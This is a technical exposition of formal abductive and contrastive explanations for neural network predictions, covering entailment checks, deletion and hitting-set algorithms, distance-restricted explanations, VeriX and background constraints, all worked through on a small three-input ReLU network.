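Contradictory premises entail everything, so Ignatiev and colleagues require an explanation to be consistent with F. They observe that this needs no checking when C describes an instance. Coverage, applied to that instance, guarantees an assignment that satisfies both F and C. That assignment still satisfies both no matter how many facts we delete from C, so the premises remain consistent.

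The check becomes necessary when C comes from somewhere else. Someone may hand-write a list of facts that no single input can satisfy, or ask about an instance outside the bounds. Someone may also add background knowledge to F, for instance that no patient under ten has had a hip replacement, and then encounter a record that breaks the rule.

A faulty encoding can cause the same problem. The wrong bound on h₂ in the previous section left the instance (0, 1, 1) with no satisfying assignment. A solver will therefore confirm both that this instance entails class 1 and that it entails class 2.

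The remedy is to first use the solver to check whether C ∧ F is satisfiable, without ¬E. This usually takes little computation when C fixes every feature, because the inputs determine the other variables. If C ∧ F is unsatisfiable for an instance within the bounds, F lacks coverage. A satisfiable result shows only that F covers that one instance. For example, (1, 1, 0) passes the test despite the wrong bound, even though the same formula lets the solver "prove" the false claim that x₂ = 1 guarantees class 1.

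### Correct about the network

Carvalho and colleagues write that logical consequence serves for "guaranteeing the correctness of predictions made by ANNs" (artificial neural networks). Their introduction defines an explanation as correct if no instance with the stated values gets a different prediction, so the guarantee covers what the network predicts, not whether the patient in their example really has flu. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defines sufficiency in the same way, by comparing the classifier's output for one input with its output for others, without reference to the true class.

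The instance's true class doesn't appear in the formulas. C lists feature values, F describes the network, and E names the class that the network predicted. Suppose the instance (1, 1, 0) belongs to class 2, so that the network has misclassified it. The proofs stay the same, and the explanations of the wrong prediction are as valid as those of any correct one.

Work on robustness often uses the true label, which makes the two kinds of guarantee easy to confuse. Tjeng and colleagues call a network robust at an image if the true label has the highest score for every permitted change to the image. A network is therefore not robust at an image it misclassifies, because leaving the image unchanged counts as a permitted change. Even here, the true label comes from a person who looked at the original image, and the definition rests on the assumption that the label stays correct after a permitted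 change, such as a slight alteration to a 7.

An explanation can't rely on any such assumption, because the inputs that agree with it may have little else in common. If sneezing and a headache guarantee a prediction of flu, the network will predict flu for a child with a cold and an adult with hay fever who both have those symptoms. Once we know that two people who fit the description have different illnesses, the guarantee means that the network is wrong about at least one of them. This may be the most useful thing about a guarantee for someone debugging a network, because it shows how far a mistake extends.

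### The guarantee comes from dropping premises

If C fixes every feature, C ∧ F ⊨ E provides very little information. Only one input agrees with C, so the solver repeats the forward computation, but with more computation than the network needs. Boumazouza and colleagues call the set of all features a trivial explanation. Marques-Silva remarks that if redundant features in an explanation were acceptable, one could argue for always reporting every feature.

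At the other extreme, C is empty. F alone entails E only if the network predicts the same class for every input in the feature space, a case Marques-Silva excludes by requiring classifiers to be non-constant. Kolárik and colleagues show both extremes on a toy network with three inputs, using the sample (1, 1, 3), which receives scores of 5 and −5. The formula for the network, the feature space and the negated class is satisfiable, so some input gets the other class. Adding all three feature values makes the formula unsatisfiable.

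Dropping any fact from C makes the claim stronger, because more inputs have to get the same class. In the example network, the feature space is a cube. Fixing all three features leaves a point, fixing two leaves a line segment, and fixing one leaves a square with infinitely many inputs.

When only x₁ is fixed, at x₁ = 1, the first neuron's input is x₂ + 0.5, which is always positive, so h₁ = x₂ + 0.5 and class 1 scores 2x₂ + 1. The second neuron's input is x₃ − 1, which is never positive, so h₂ = 0 and class 2 scores 0.5. Class 1 therefore scores at least 1 everywhere on the square and wins by at least 0.5.

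A solver gets there by looking for an assignment with o₁ ≤ o₂, and it has four combinations of binary variables to consider:

- Both combinations with a₁ = 0 require x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible.
- With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, h₂ is 0, so o₁ ≤ o₂ becomes 2x₂ + 1 ≤ 0.5, which is also impossible.
- With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1, x₃ must be 1. The second neuron then receives exactly zero, h₂ is 0 again, and the same inequality fails.

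No combination is left, so x₁ = 1 entails class 1 whatever x₂ and x₃ are.

Neither of the other two facts about the instance, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, guarantees the prediction on its own. The input (0, 1, 1) from the previous section is a counterexample for x₂ = 1, and (0, 0, 0), with scores of 0 and 0.5, is one for x₃ = 0. Anyone can confirm both counterexamples by running the network once on each input. The positive result for x₁ = 1 is harder to check independently because it depends on the solver having correctly ruled out every case, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that sophisticated solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.

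## How does entailment turn into an explanation?

If x₁ = 1, the network is guaranteed to predict class 1, whatever the values of x₂ and x₃. So x₁ = 1 explains why the network put the instance (1, 1, 0) in class 1. To get such explanations for networks with more than three features, we need a definition of a good explanation and an algorithm that finds one.

### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

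Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, builds the definition in two steps. Let v be the instance and c its predicted class. A set S of features is sufficient when the following holds:

for every input x in the feature space, if x agrees with v on every feature in S, then the network gives x the class c.

A set of features S is sufficient when C ∧ F ⊨ E still holds after we delete from C every fact about a feature outside S. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

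Three features give eight possible sets, few enough to check them all for the instance (1, 1, 0):

| Facts kept | Do they guarantee class 1? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | (0, 0, 0) |
| x₁ = 1 | yes | |
| x₂ = 1 | no | (0, 1, 1) |
| x₃ = 0 | no | (0, 0, 0) |
| any two of the three | yes | |
| all three | yes | |

Five sets are sufficient, but only {x₁ = 1} and {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0} are abductive explanations. The set {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1} is not one because x₂ = 1 is redundant.

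Both explanations are minimal, because removing any fact from either one makes it insufficient. Only {x₁ = 1} is minimum, meaning that no sufficient set has fewer facts. The difference matters in practice because a minimal explanation is fairly easy to compute, while a minimum one can be very hard.

### From abduction to neural networks

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word "abduction" for reasoning from an observation back to a hypothesis that would explain it. Logicians later made this precise. Given a background theory, an observation and a list of hypotheses, an explanation is a set of hypotheses from the list that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation.

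*Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2016) gives a small example, shown here with different letters. In its theory, p implies s, and q and r together imply s. The observation is s, and the hypotheses are p, q and r. Then {p} explains s, and so does {q, r}. The example network happens to have the same structure, where x₁ = 1 corresponds to p and the other two facts correspond to q and r.

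To explain a prediction, we take the encoding F as the theory, the predicted class E as the observation and the instance's feature values as the hypotheses. Calling this abduction is slightly misleading, because abduction normally involves a guess, as when a doctor infers flu from a fever that has other possible causes. Here we already know that all the hypotheses are true, because they describe the instance, and we only have to find which of them are needed, together with F, to entail E.

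The second idea behind these explanations is the prime implicant, which W. V. Quine used in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas. An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of simple facts that entails it, and it is prime if dropping any fact breaks the entailment. C ∧ F ⊨ E means that no assignment makes C and F true and E false, which is equivalent to C ⊨ (F → E). An abductive explanation is therefore a prime implicant of F → E that uses only facts from the instance. Prime implicants were originally defined for propositional logic, in which every variable is true or false. By 1991 logicians had extended them to first-order logic, and explaining a network with real-valued features requires that extension.

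Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain the decisions of classifiers that work with probabilities. One of their examples decides whether to admit a student on the basis of four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. A student with all four is admitted, and there are three explanations:

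- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first application and a passed exam
- first application, a passed exam and good grades

A student applying for the first time has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades. The student is rejected, and the only explanation for this decision is the failed exam together with the poor grades.

The number of explanations can grow quickly. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives using their votes on 16 issues. They found 30 explanations for its classification of one Republican, and the two shortest contained nine votes each.

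Their method first compiles the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of questions whose answers lead to a final "yes" or "no". It can then read all the prime implicants from the diagram, but the diagram's size can grow exponentially with the number of features. In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues avoided this step by writing the classifier as a formula and using a solver to check one set of facts at a time, which made the approach usable for neural networks.

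### Deleting facts one at a time

Their first algorithm needs little explanation:

1. Start with all the facts about the instance.
2. Pick a fact that has not been tested yet, and ask the solver whether the other remaining facts still entail the prediction.
3. If they do, delete the fact. If they don't, keep it.
4. Repeat until every fact has been tested once.

An instance with 32 features has more than four billion subsets, but this algorithm makes only 32 calls to the solver.

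One pass is enough, because a fact that was needed when the algorithm tested it cannot become redundant after later deletions. Let R be the set that the algorithm returns. R is sufficient because the full instance is sufficient and every deletion left a sufficient set. Now take any fact f in R. When the algorithm tested f, the solver found a counterexample, which is an input that agrees with all the other facts remaining at that moment but gets a different class. Later deletions only shorten the list, so this input also agrees with every fact in R other than f. R without f is therefore not sufficient. Any smaller subset of R is missing at least one fact, and the counterexample for that fact shows that the subset is not sufficient either.

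The argument relies on monotonicity. Because adding premises never destroys an entailment, removing them never creates one. The argument would fail under a looser standard, such as requiring that 95% of matching inputs get the class. Fixing a feature at an unfavourable value can lower that percentage, and freeing the feature can raise it again, so a fact that was found necessary might later turn out to be unnecessary.

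On the instance (1, 1, 0), with the facts tested in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the algorithm does the following:

| Fact tested | Other remaining facts | Solver's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | class 1 always wins, by at least 0.5 | delete |
| x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 0 | counterexample (0, 0, 0), with scores 0 and 0.5 | keep |
| x₃ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | counterexample (0, 1, 1), with scores 1 and 1.5 | keep |

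It returns {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0}. The reverse order gives a different result:

| Fact tested | Other remaining facts | Solver's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | the scores are always 3 and 0.5 | delete |
| x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1 | class 1 always wins, by at least 0.5 | delete |
| x₁ = 1 | none | counterexample (0, 0, 0), with scores 0 and 0.5 | keep |

This time it returns {x₁ = 1}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with x₁ produce the longer explanation and the other four produce the shorter one.

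So the algorithm can discard x₁ = 1, the only fact that guarantees the prediction by itself, just because it came first. A feature's absence from one abductive explanation shows only that the facts in that explanation are enough to guarantee the prediction, not that the feature is unimportant.

The order in which the algorithm tests inputs visibly affects explanations of images. Ignatiev and colleagues explained predictions about handwritten digits by testing pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The explanations ended up in the bottom part of the image because the algorithm had already deleted the top part. They concede that such explanations give a user no reasonable hint about why the network recognised the digit. Testing the pixels far from the centre first moved the explanation towards the middle of the image, where the digit is. Both explanations are equally correct,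 so choosing between them requires a criterion other than logical correctness.

If the solver runs out of time on a test, the safe response is to keep the fact. The final set is still sufficient, though it may contain redundant facts.

### Finding the fewest features

Some order of deletion always leads to a minimum explanation, because the algorithm will delete every feature outside that explanation if it tests those features first. But this order isn't known in advance, and there are too many orders to try them all. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted their second algorithm from the 2016 work on abduction. It starts with an empty explanation and uses each counterexample to build it up.

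Suppose a candidate set fails and the solver returns a counterexample. Let D be the set of features on which the counterexample differs from the instance. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from D. If a set contained none, the counterexample would match the instance on every feature in the set and still get a different class, so the set would not be sufficient. The algorithm collects these sets D, and its next candidate is always a minimum hitting set, which is a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each D.

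For the instance (1, 1, 0), a run can go like this:

1. There is nothing to hit yet, so the first candidate is the empty set. The solver returns (0, 0, 0), which differs from the instance in x₁ and x₂. Every sufficient set must contain x₁ or x₂.
2. The smallest hitting sets are {x₁} and {x₂}. Say the algorithm tries {x₂}. With only x₂ = 1 fixed, the solver returns (0, 1, 1), which differs in x₁ and x₃. Every sufficient set must also contain x₁ or x₃.
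3. The only hitting set with one feature is now {x₁}. The solver proves that x₁ = 1 entails class 1, and the algorithm stops.

No sufficient set can be smaller than the result, because every sufficient set hits all the collected sets and the algorithm chose the smallest set that does. The algorithm also stops eventually, because each failure rules out at least the candidate that failed and there are finitely many candidates.

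The search may take a long time, however, because in the worst case the number of solver calls grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding a minimum hitting set is also NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that modern solvers manage it in practice. The underlying difficulty is that the search must determine whether there is a small set of features such that all inputs sharing those feature values get the same class, and a single solver call checks this for only one set.

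The most informative counterexamples change as few features as possible. In the first step, the solver could have returned (0, 0, 1), which gets scores of 0 and 1.5 and differs from the instance in all three features. The algorithm would have learned from it only that a sufficient set can't be empty.

Explanations are much easier to compute for some simpler classifiers. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding a minimum explanation for a linear classifier takes little more than sorting a list. The paper's example classifier guesses whether a radio listener is young or old from whether they like each of four stations. For one listener, "young" leads by 2.56. If we let the listener's opinion of just one station vary, the lead can fall by at most 6.43 for station 1, 5.90 for station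 2, 0 for station 3 and 2.49 for station 4. Letting the opinions of stations 3 and 4 vary together leaves a lead of at least 0.07, while letting either of the other two vary could eliminate it. The minimum explanation is therefore the listener's opinions of stations 1 and 2.

The method works because the worst cases of the separate features add up. In a ReLU network they don't, because the effect of freeing one feature can depend on the values of the others, so there is no fixed list of effects to sort. In the example network, freeing x₃ has no effect when x₁ is fixed at 1, but it can raise the score of class 2 by one point when x₁ is 0.

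### What could change the prediction

An abductive explanation answers the question "Why this class?" People often want to know why the model did not predict a different class, for example why a bank did not approve a loan. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) define contrastive explanations for such questions in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*. A contrastive explanation is a set Y of features such that changing only the instance's values for features in Y can change its class, and no proper subset of Y is enough to do so.

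Changing any single feature of (1, 1, 0) leaves the prediction at class 1, because the other two feature values guarantee it. Changing x₁ and x₂ gives (0, 0, 0), which is class 2, and changing x₁ and x₃ gives (0, 1, 1), which is also class 2. Changing x₂ and x₃ cannot produce class 2, because x₁ = 1 alone guarantees class 1. The contrastive explanations are therefore {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

A contrastive explanation gives a much weaker guarantee than an abductive one. It guarantees only that some change to the features it lists alters the prediction, and most changes to them may not. For instance, lowering x₁ and x₂ from 1 to 0.9 still gives class 1 by a wide margin. Anyone who wants to act on the explanation also needs the feature values from the counterexample.

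To compute a contrastive explanation, we can start with every feature free and fix the features one at a time to the instance's values. If fixing a feature rules out every other class, we free it again. In the order x₃, x₂, x₁, we first fix x₃ = 0, which still allows (0, 0, 0), a point with a different class, so x₃ stays fixed. Also fixing either x₂ or x₁ would force class 1, so both stay free, and the explanation is {x₁, x₂}. More refined methods need only a logarithmic number of solver calls, whereas the known methods for finding a single abductive explanation need a linear number in the worst case.

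Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. The minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, which are the two abductive explanations. A minimal set that hits both of these must contain x₁ and either x₂ or x₃, which gives back the contrastive explanations.

This always works because a set S of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If S contains no feature from some contrastive explanation Y, we can fix everything in S, vary Y and get a different class, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, varying the features outside S can change the class, so those features include a contrastive explanation that has no feature in S. The abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal sets that contain a feature from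 every contrastive explanation. Swapping the two kinds of explanation in this argument shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that contain a feature from every abductive explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues derived this result in their 2020 paper from a theory of fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. When a machine misbehaves, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working properly, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the fault. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. An abductive explanation corresponds to a conflict, and a contrastive explanation corresponds to a diagnosis.

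If changing one feature alone can change the prediction, the duality implies that this feature belongs to every abductive explanation, so we know this without computing any of them. It also implies, as Marques-Silva notes, that a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. A feature that appears in neither kind is irrelevant to the prediction, so we can use this to check whether an applicant's sex or age played any part in a decision.

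The duality also lets a program list all the explanations of a prediction. The 2020 paper did this on six datasets for boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Predictions of whether a loan would go bad had 1.8 abductive explanations on average, and predictions of credit risk in a German dataset had 59, which took about 17 seconds to list. Contrastive explanations were shorter than abductive ones on every dataset. Their average length ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 features across the datasets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for abductive explanations.

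In another experiment, the same kind of classifier learned to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from fakes that a neural network had generated. For one real image of a 6, the program found many single-pixel contrastive explanations, and a large share of these pixels lay near the edge of the image, far from the digit. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there and the real images rarely did, so the classifier had learned to detect this defect. I doubt a user would guess this from the prediction alone.

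With more than two classes, "Why not?" can refer to any other class or to a particular one. If a patient asks why the network did not predict hay fever, changes that make it predict migraine do not answer the question. The procedure that restores values one at a time can be adapted to a particular class, but the duality holds only when a change to any other class counts as an answer.

### The first experiments on neural networks

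Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They used a laptop and allowed 30 minutes to explain every instance in a dataset. The table gives averages per instance for five of the datasets, with the MILP solver:

| Dataset | Features in the data | Features in a minimal explanation | Features in a minimum explanation | Seconds, minimal | Seconds, minimum |
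|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | not finished | 0.85 | not finished |

Minimal explanations took less than a second to compute on average for all 12 datasets, and contained 60.5% of the features on average. The search for minimum explanations finished in time on only nine of the datasets. On those nine, minimum explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for minimal ones. Minimum explanations thus left out about one more feature in every twenty, but took up to roughly 50 times as long to compute, and the paper calls their overall advantage questionable.

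An explanation that contains more than half of the features is fairly long. Nine of the 12 datasets had at least one instance whose only abductive explanation was the complete list of its features. But on the australian dataset, a single feature out of 14 was enough to guarantee one prediction.

Ignatiev and colleagues also explained predictions for the Republican whose votes Shih and colleagues had used. The explanations for four separately trained neural networks contained three to five votes, compared with nine for the earlier classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but one politician's votes seem too little evidence for that. The explanations describe different functions, and a network can have short explanations because it ignores most of its input, whether or not that input matters.

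The images of digits were much harder to explain. Each has 784 pixels, though the networks had only 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to distinguish two digits, such as 1 and 3. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average and contained 64% of the pixels, or roughly 500. The SMT solvers produced no explanations within an hour, and no solver found a minimum one in that time. These results come from a first prototype, and later algorithms are considerably faster.

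### What the guarantee adds to an explanation

Marques-Silva and colleagues write an abductive explanation as a rule, such as IF x₁ = 1 THEN class 1. This rule came from one instance but covers every input with x₁ = 1, including (1, 0.3, 0.9). One proof explains the predictions for all these inputs, because whether the explanation is sufficient and free of redundancy depends only on the facts in the rule.

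Two such rules can both correctly explain the same prediction even if they have no feature in common, as with {x₁ = 1} and {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0}. Users of heuristic explanation tools often find that two tools give different explanations and don't know which to believe. Marques-Silva remarks that, logically, such differences may only mean that the prediction has several explanations. But rules for different classes can never match the same input. In the example network, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 guarantee class 2, and this rule conflicts with the first explanation on x₁ and with the second on x₂.

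A single input can refute a rule, as the flu example showed. A statement that headache contributed 0.3 to the prediction of flu is much harder to test, because it doesn't specify what the network will predict for any particular patient.

Checking that no fact in the rule is redundant is even easier, because it takes only one counterexample per fact, and the deletion algorithm finds these as it runs.

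Redundant features in an explanation are easy to overlook, even when people consider the model transparent. Marques-Silva describes a decision tree that tests five features of a tic-tac-toe board before making a prediction. Two of those features guarantee the prediction whatever values the other three take, so the obvious explanation, the path through the tree with all five tests, includes three redundant ones.

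Rules that fix features to exact values are narrow when the features are continuous. IF x₁ = 1 covers only inputs where x₁ is exactly 1, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction at 0.99. A rule about a patient who weighs exactly 70 kilograms would apply to very few other people. Explanations can also use ranges or sets of values, since the logic doesn't require equations. In the example network, the hardest case for class 1 is x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, where its lead over class 2 is 3x₁ − 2.5. The network therefore predicts class 1 whenever x₁ is greater than 5/6. The rule IF x₁ > 5/6 covers a sixth of the feature space, while the original rule covers only one face of the cube.

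## Over which inputs should the guarantee hold?

The fact x₂ = 1 does not explain why the example network puts (1, 1, 0) in class 1, because the network puts (0, 1, 1), which also has x₂ = 1, in class 2. But suppose the features describe patients, and no patient can have both x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1. Then (0, 1, 1) cannot describe a patient, and it seems odd to reject x₂ = 1 as an explanation because of it.

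A guarantee of this kind means that every input in some region R that agrees with the stated facts gets the predicted class. So far, R has been the whole feature space. To use a smaller region, we write it as a formula and add it to the premises, so the solver checks whether C ∧ F ∧ R ⊨ E. Because entailment is monotonic, facts that suffice over one region also suffice over any region inside it. Shrinking R therefore never lengthens the shortest explanation and may shorten it, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

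### All combinations of feature values

Ignatiev et al. and Carvalho et al. let every free feature take any value within its bounds. The user has to choose only those bounds, and the method needs no data. The region is also the same for every instance, so an explanation can serve as a general rule.

Many combinations of values never occur, but the solver has to consider them all. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes explanations longer than necessary. Images are the extreme case. If every pixel can take any value, nearly every input looks like static, and a single such input that the network classifies as a 3 is enough to force another pixel into the explanation of a 1. This is probably one reason the explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues found for handwritten digits contained about 500 pixels.

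### A ball around the instance

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) considers only inputs within a distance ε of the instance. Distance is commonly measured as the largest change to any single feature. The allowed inputs then form a box, which the solver can represent with only two more inequalities per feature. Several recent papers on neural networks define explanations over a similar neighbourhood, including *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) and a paper by Boumazouza and colleagues.

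Take ε = 0.3 for the instance (1, 1, 0). The worst point for class 1 is (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), where the scores are 1.8 and 0.5. Class 1 wins everywhere in the box, so the empty set is sufficient. With ε = 0.6, the worst point is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), where class 1 loses by 0.6 to 0.7. We now have to fix something, and any one of the three features will do. The same arithmetic gives the explanations for every ε:

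| ε | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| below 0.583 | the empty set |
| from 0.583 to just below 0.625 | {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₃} |
| from 0.625 to just below 0.875 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 0.875 and above | {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} |

The last row matches the explanations for the whole feature space. The number of explanations falls from three to two at ε = 0.625, which contradicts a remark by Huang and Marques-Silva that it never falls as ε grows. They prove the slightly different claim that a set of features that can change the prediction at one distance can also change it at any larger distance.

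An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of the instance that gets a different class, and a network is ε-robust at the instance if no such input exists. The empty set of features is sufficient exactly when the network is ε-robust. At larger distances, an abductive explanation lists features that, when fixed, leave no adversarial example. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives a matching result that links contrastive explanations to the existence of adversarial examples. At ε = 0.3 the example network has no adversarial example, so it has no contrastive explanation.

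This connection lets the deletion algorithm use existing robustness tools as its solver. The tool must hold chosen features fixed, report only genuine adversarial examples and find one whenever one exists. Huang and Marques-Silva used a verifier called Marabou to explain predictions by 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, at ε = 0.05 and 0.1. Earlier methods for the whole feature space had handled a few tens of ReLUs. Part of the gain comes from solving an easier problem, since the guarantee only has to hold within distance ε of the input. Explanations took longer to compute at the larger ε.

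A distance-restricted explanation holds only within distance ε of the input it explains. At ε = 0.6, x₃ = 0 explains the prediction for (1, 1, 0), yet (0, 0, 0) also has x₃ = 0 and gets class 2. This doesn't contradict the explanation, because (0, 0, 0) lies outside the box, but a reader who sees only "x₃ = 0" could easily mistake it for a general rule.

Yes-or-no features cause a further problem. If sneezing is coded as 0 or 1 and ε is 0.3, no input in the box has a different value for sneezing, so the algorithm can always delete sneezing from the explanation, even if the network uses no other feature. An auditor who used such explanations to check whether a bank's network relies on an applicant's sex would never find that it does.

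### VeriX

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, applied the idea to images. Their system runs the deletion algorithm on the pixels, using Marabou as the solver and allowing changes of up to ε. It keeps the solver's counterexample for every pixel that stays in the explanation, to show how the prediction could change.

The order in which pixels are tested matters here too. VeriX changes each pixel alone, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and then tests the pixels with the smallest effect first. On handwritten digits with ε = 5%, the resulting explanations averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds per image, compared with 294 pixels and 157 seconds for a random order. On traffic signs with ε = 0.5%, they averaged 357 pixels, compared with 384 for a random order, and took 854 seconds per image.

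The 181 pixels are 23% of a digit image, whereas Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations contained 64%. The two experiments used different networks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of ε alone. The guarantees are also very different. VeriX's guarantee allows each pixel outside the explanation to change by only 5% of the brightness range, so it doesn't cover a black pixel turning white.

Wu and colleagues use an image of a 0 to show how strongly the result depends on ε. At ε = 100%, few pixels are free, and more become free as ε shrinks. At 1%, all of them are free, so the explanation is empty. They acknowledge that choosing ε is difficult, and suggest colouring each pixel according to the largest ε at which it becomes free. The user then sees a series of explanations and can pick the one that suits the application. On the 0, the pixels that become free only at the smallest ε roughly trace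 the digit.

The explanations also contain black background pixels. This makes sense because guaranteeing a prediction of 2 requires both the white strokes of the 2 and black pixels where extra strokes would make it a 0 or a 3.

VeriX can also explain networks that output a number. One of the test networks uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Here E is the statement that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance δ of its original value. The explanations mostly followed the painted lines, but some included bare tarmac near the bottom of the picture, where the absence of a line is informative.

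### Background knowledge as premises

We can shrink the region more selectively by excluding only the inputs that cannot occur. If we know that x₃ is never greater than x₁, we can add x₃ ≤ x₁ to the premises, which rules out (0, 1, 1). The second neuron then always outputs 0, so class 2 always scores 0.5. Class 1 scores at least 1 whenever x₂ = 1, so x₂ = 1 is sufficient on its own, and the explanations become {x₁} and {x₂}. The fact x₃ = 0 is still insufficient because (0, 0, 0) satisfies the constraint.

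In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) prove that for every explanation found without constraints, there is one found with constraints that uses the same facts or fewer. Their method explains the formula "constraint → decision", which treats impossible inputs as if they got the predicted class. Explaining "constraint ∧ decision" instead would make every impossible input a counterexample that the explanation has to exclude.

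Gorji and Rubin tested this on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries. The tree's path for one patient had five conditions. Without constraints, four of them were sufficient for the prediction, including that the patient was not in age group 6 and not in age group 7. Adding the premise that each patient belongs to exactly one age group produced a second explanation with three facts, one of which was that the patient was in age group 1. The second explanation is shorter but applies only to age group 1, while the first applies to groups 1 to 5. Gorji and Rubin return both because they see no neutral reason to prefer brevity to generality.

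Adding constraints can also increase the number of explanations. For one tic-tac-toe board, a decision tree's prediction had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both an X and an O, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

#### Where the constraints come from

Some constraints follow from how programmers encode the data, but most require knowledge of the subject. Yu and colleagues extract such constraints automatically by searching the training data for rules without exceptions, such as "if relationship = husband, then status = married". They did this for 62 versions of 24 public datasets, using rules with up to five conditions. For binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values, the rules shortened the smallest explanations of income predictions from 7.5 features to 3.0 on average. On three other datasets, the explanations shrank from 4.4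 to 2.8, from 4.4 to 2.5 and from 7.0 to 4.0. The same rules improve the measured correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchors.

Contrastive explanations get longer, because some of the changes they relied on are impossible. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, changing a man's marital status from separated to married would alter the prediction, but the record would still list him as "not in family", which contradicts a rule. With the rule as a premise, the relationship feature has to change too. On the income data, the shortest contrastive explanations for the neural networks grew from 1.4 to 2.2 features. In the example network, the constraint x₃ ≤ x₁ eliminates {x₁, x₃} and leaves {x₁, x₂} as the only contrastive explanation.

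A false rule damages the guarantee in the same way as a wrong bound, by excluding valid inputs from the solver's search. The average rule held for about 99% of the records that Yu and colleagues had set aside for testing, but their method found roughly 2,000 rules per dataset, so a new record could easily break one of them. Their program can reduce the list to the rules that a particular explanation needs, and a person who knows the subject can check those.

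#### Explanations that name the wrong feature

Even true constraints can produce strange explanations. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier with two yes-or-no features that answers "yes" exactly when f₁ = 0. Suppose that f₂ = 0 never occurs with f₁ = 1. Then f₂ = 0 guarantees f₁ = 0, and therefore "yes". So {f₂ = 0} is a valid abductive explanation, although the classifier ignores f₂.

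There can be a huge number of these explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier uses only the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 features, an input of all 1s has 184,756 explanations that each consist of ten features the classifier doesn't use, plus one that consists of the last feature alone.

To fix this, Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the first example, f₁ = 0 covers two possible inputs and f₂ = 0 covers only one of them, so they discard f₂ = 0. In the example network, they keep both {x₁} and {x₂}, since (1, 0, 0) matches only {x₁} and (0, 1, 0) matches only {x₂}. The test adds a lot of computation because it compares an explanation with every possible alternative.

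They also consider the region that is easiest to check, a finite dataset. A program can then check sufficiency by reading through the rows, without access to the classifier's formula. But the guarantee holds only for those rows, so an input outside the data can satisfy explanations of two different classes. If the data contain a mouse and an eagle but no platypus, "milks its young" can explain why the mouse is a mammal and "lays eggs" why the eagle is not, though a platypus does both. Continuous features make this worse. If only one patient in the data weighs exactly 70.3 kilograms, that weight alone "guarantees" the patient's class.

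### Cutting the feature space into slices

We can limit the guarantee to part of the feature space, such as patients over 60, by adding another constraint. If we require x₁ ≥ 0.5 in the example network, the explanations of (1, 1, 0) are again {x₁} and {x₂}.

*Slice and Explain* uses slices for another purpose, to speed up the entailment checks. It cuts the range of a feature in half, checks the entailment in each half, and accepts it only if both checks succeed. The two halves make up the original space, so the guarantee and the explanations stay the same. Within a slice, the bounds on each neuron are tighter and more neurons are stable, so each check may be easier.

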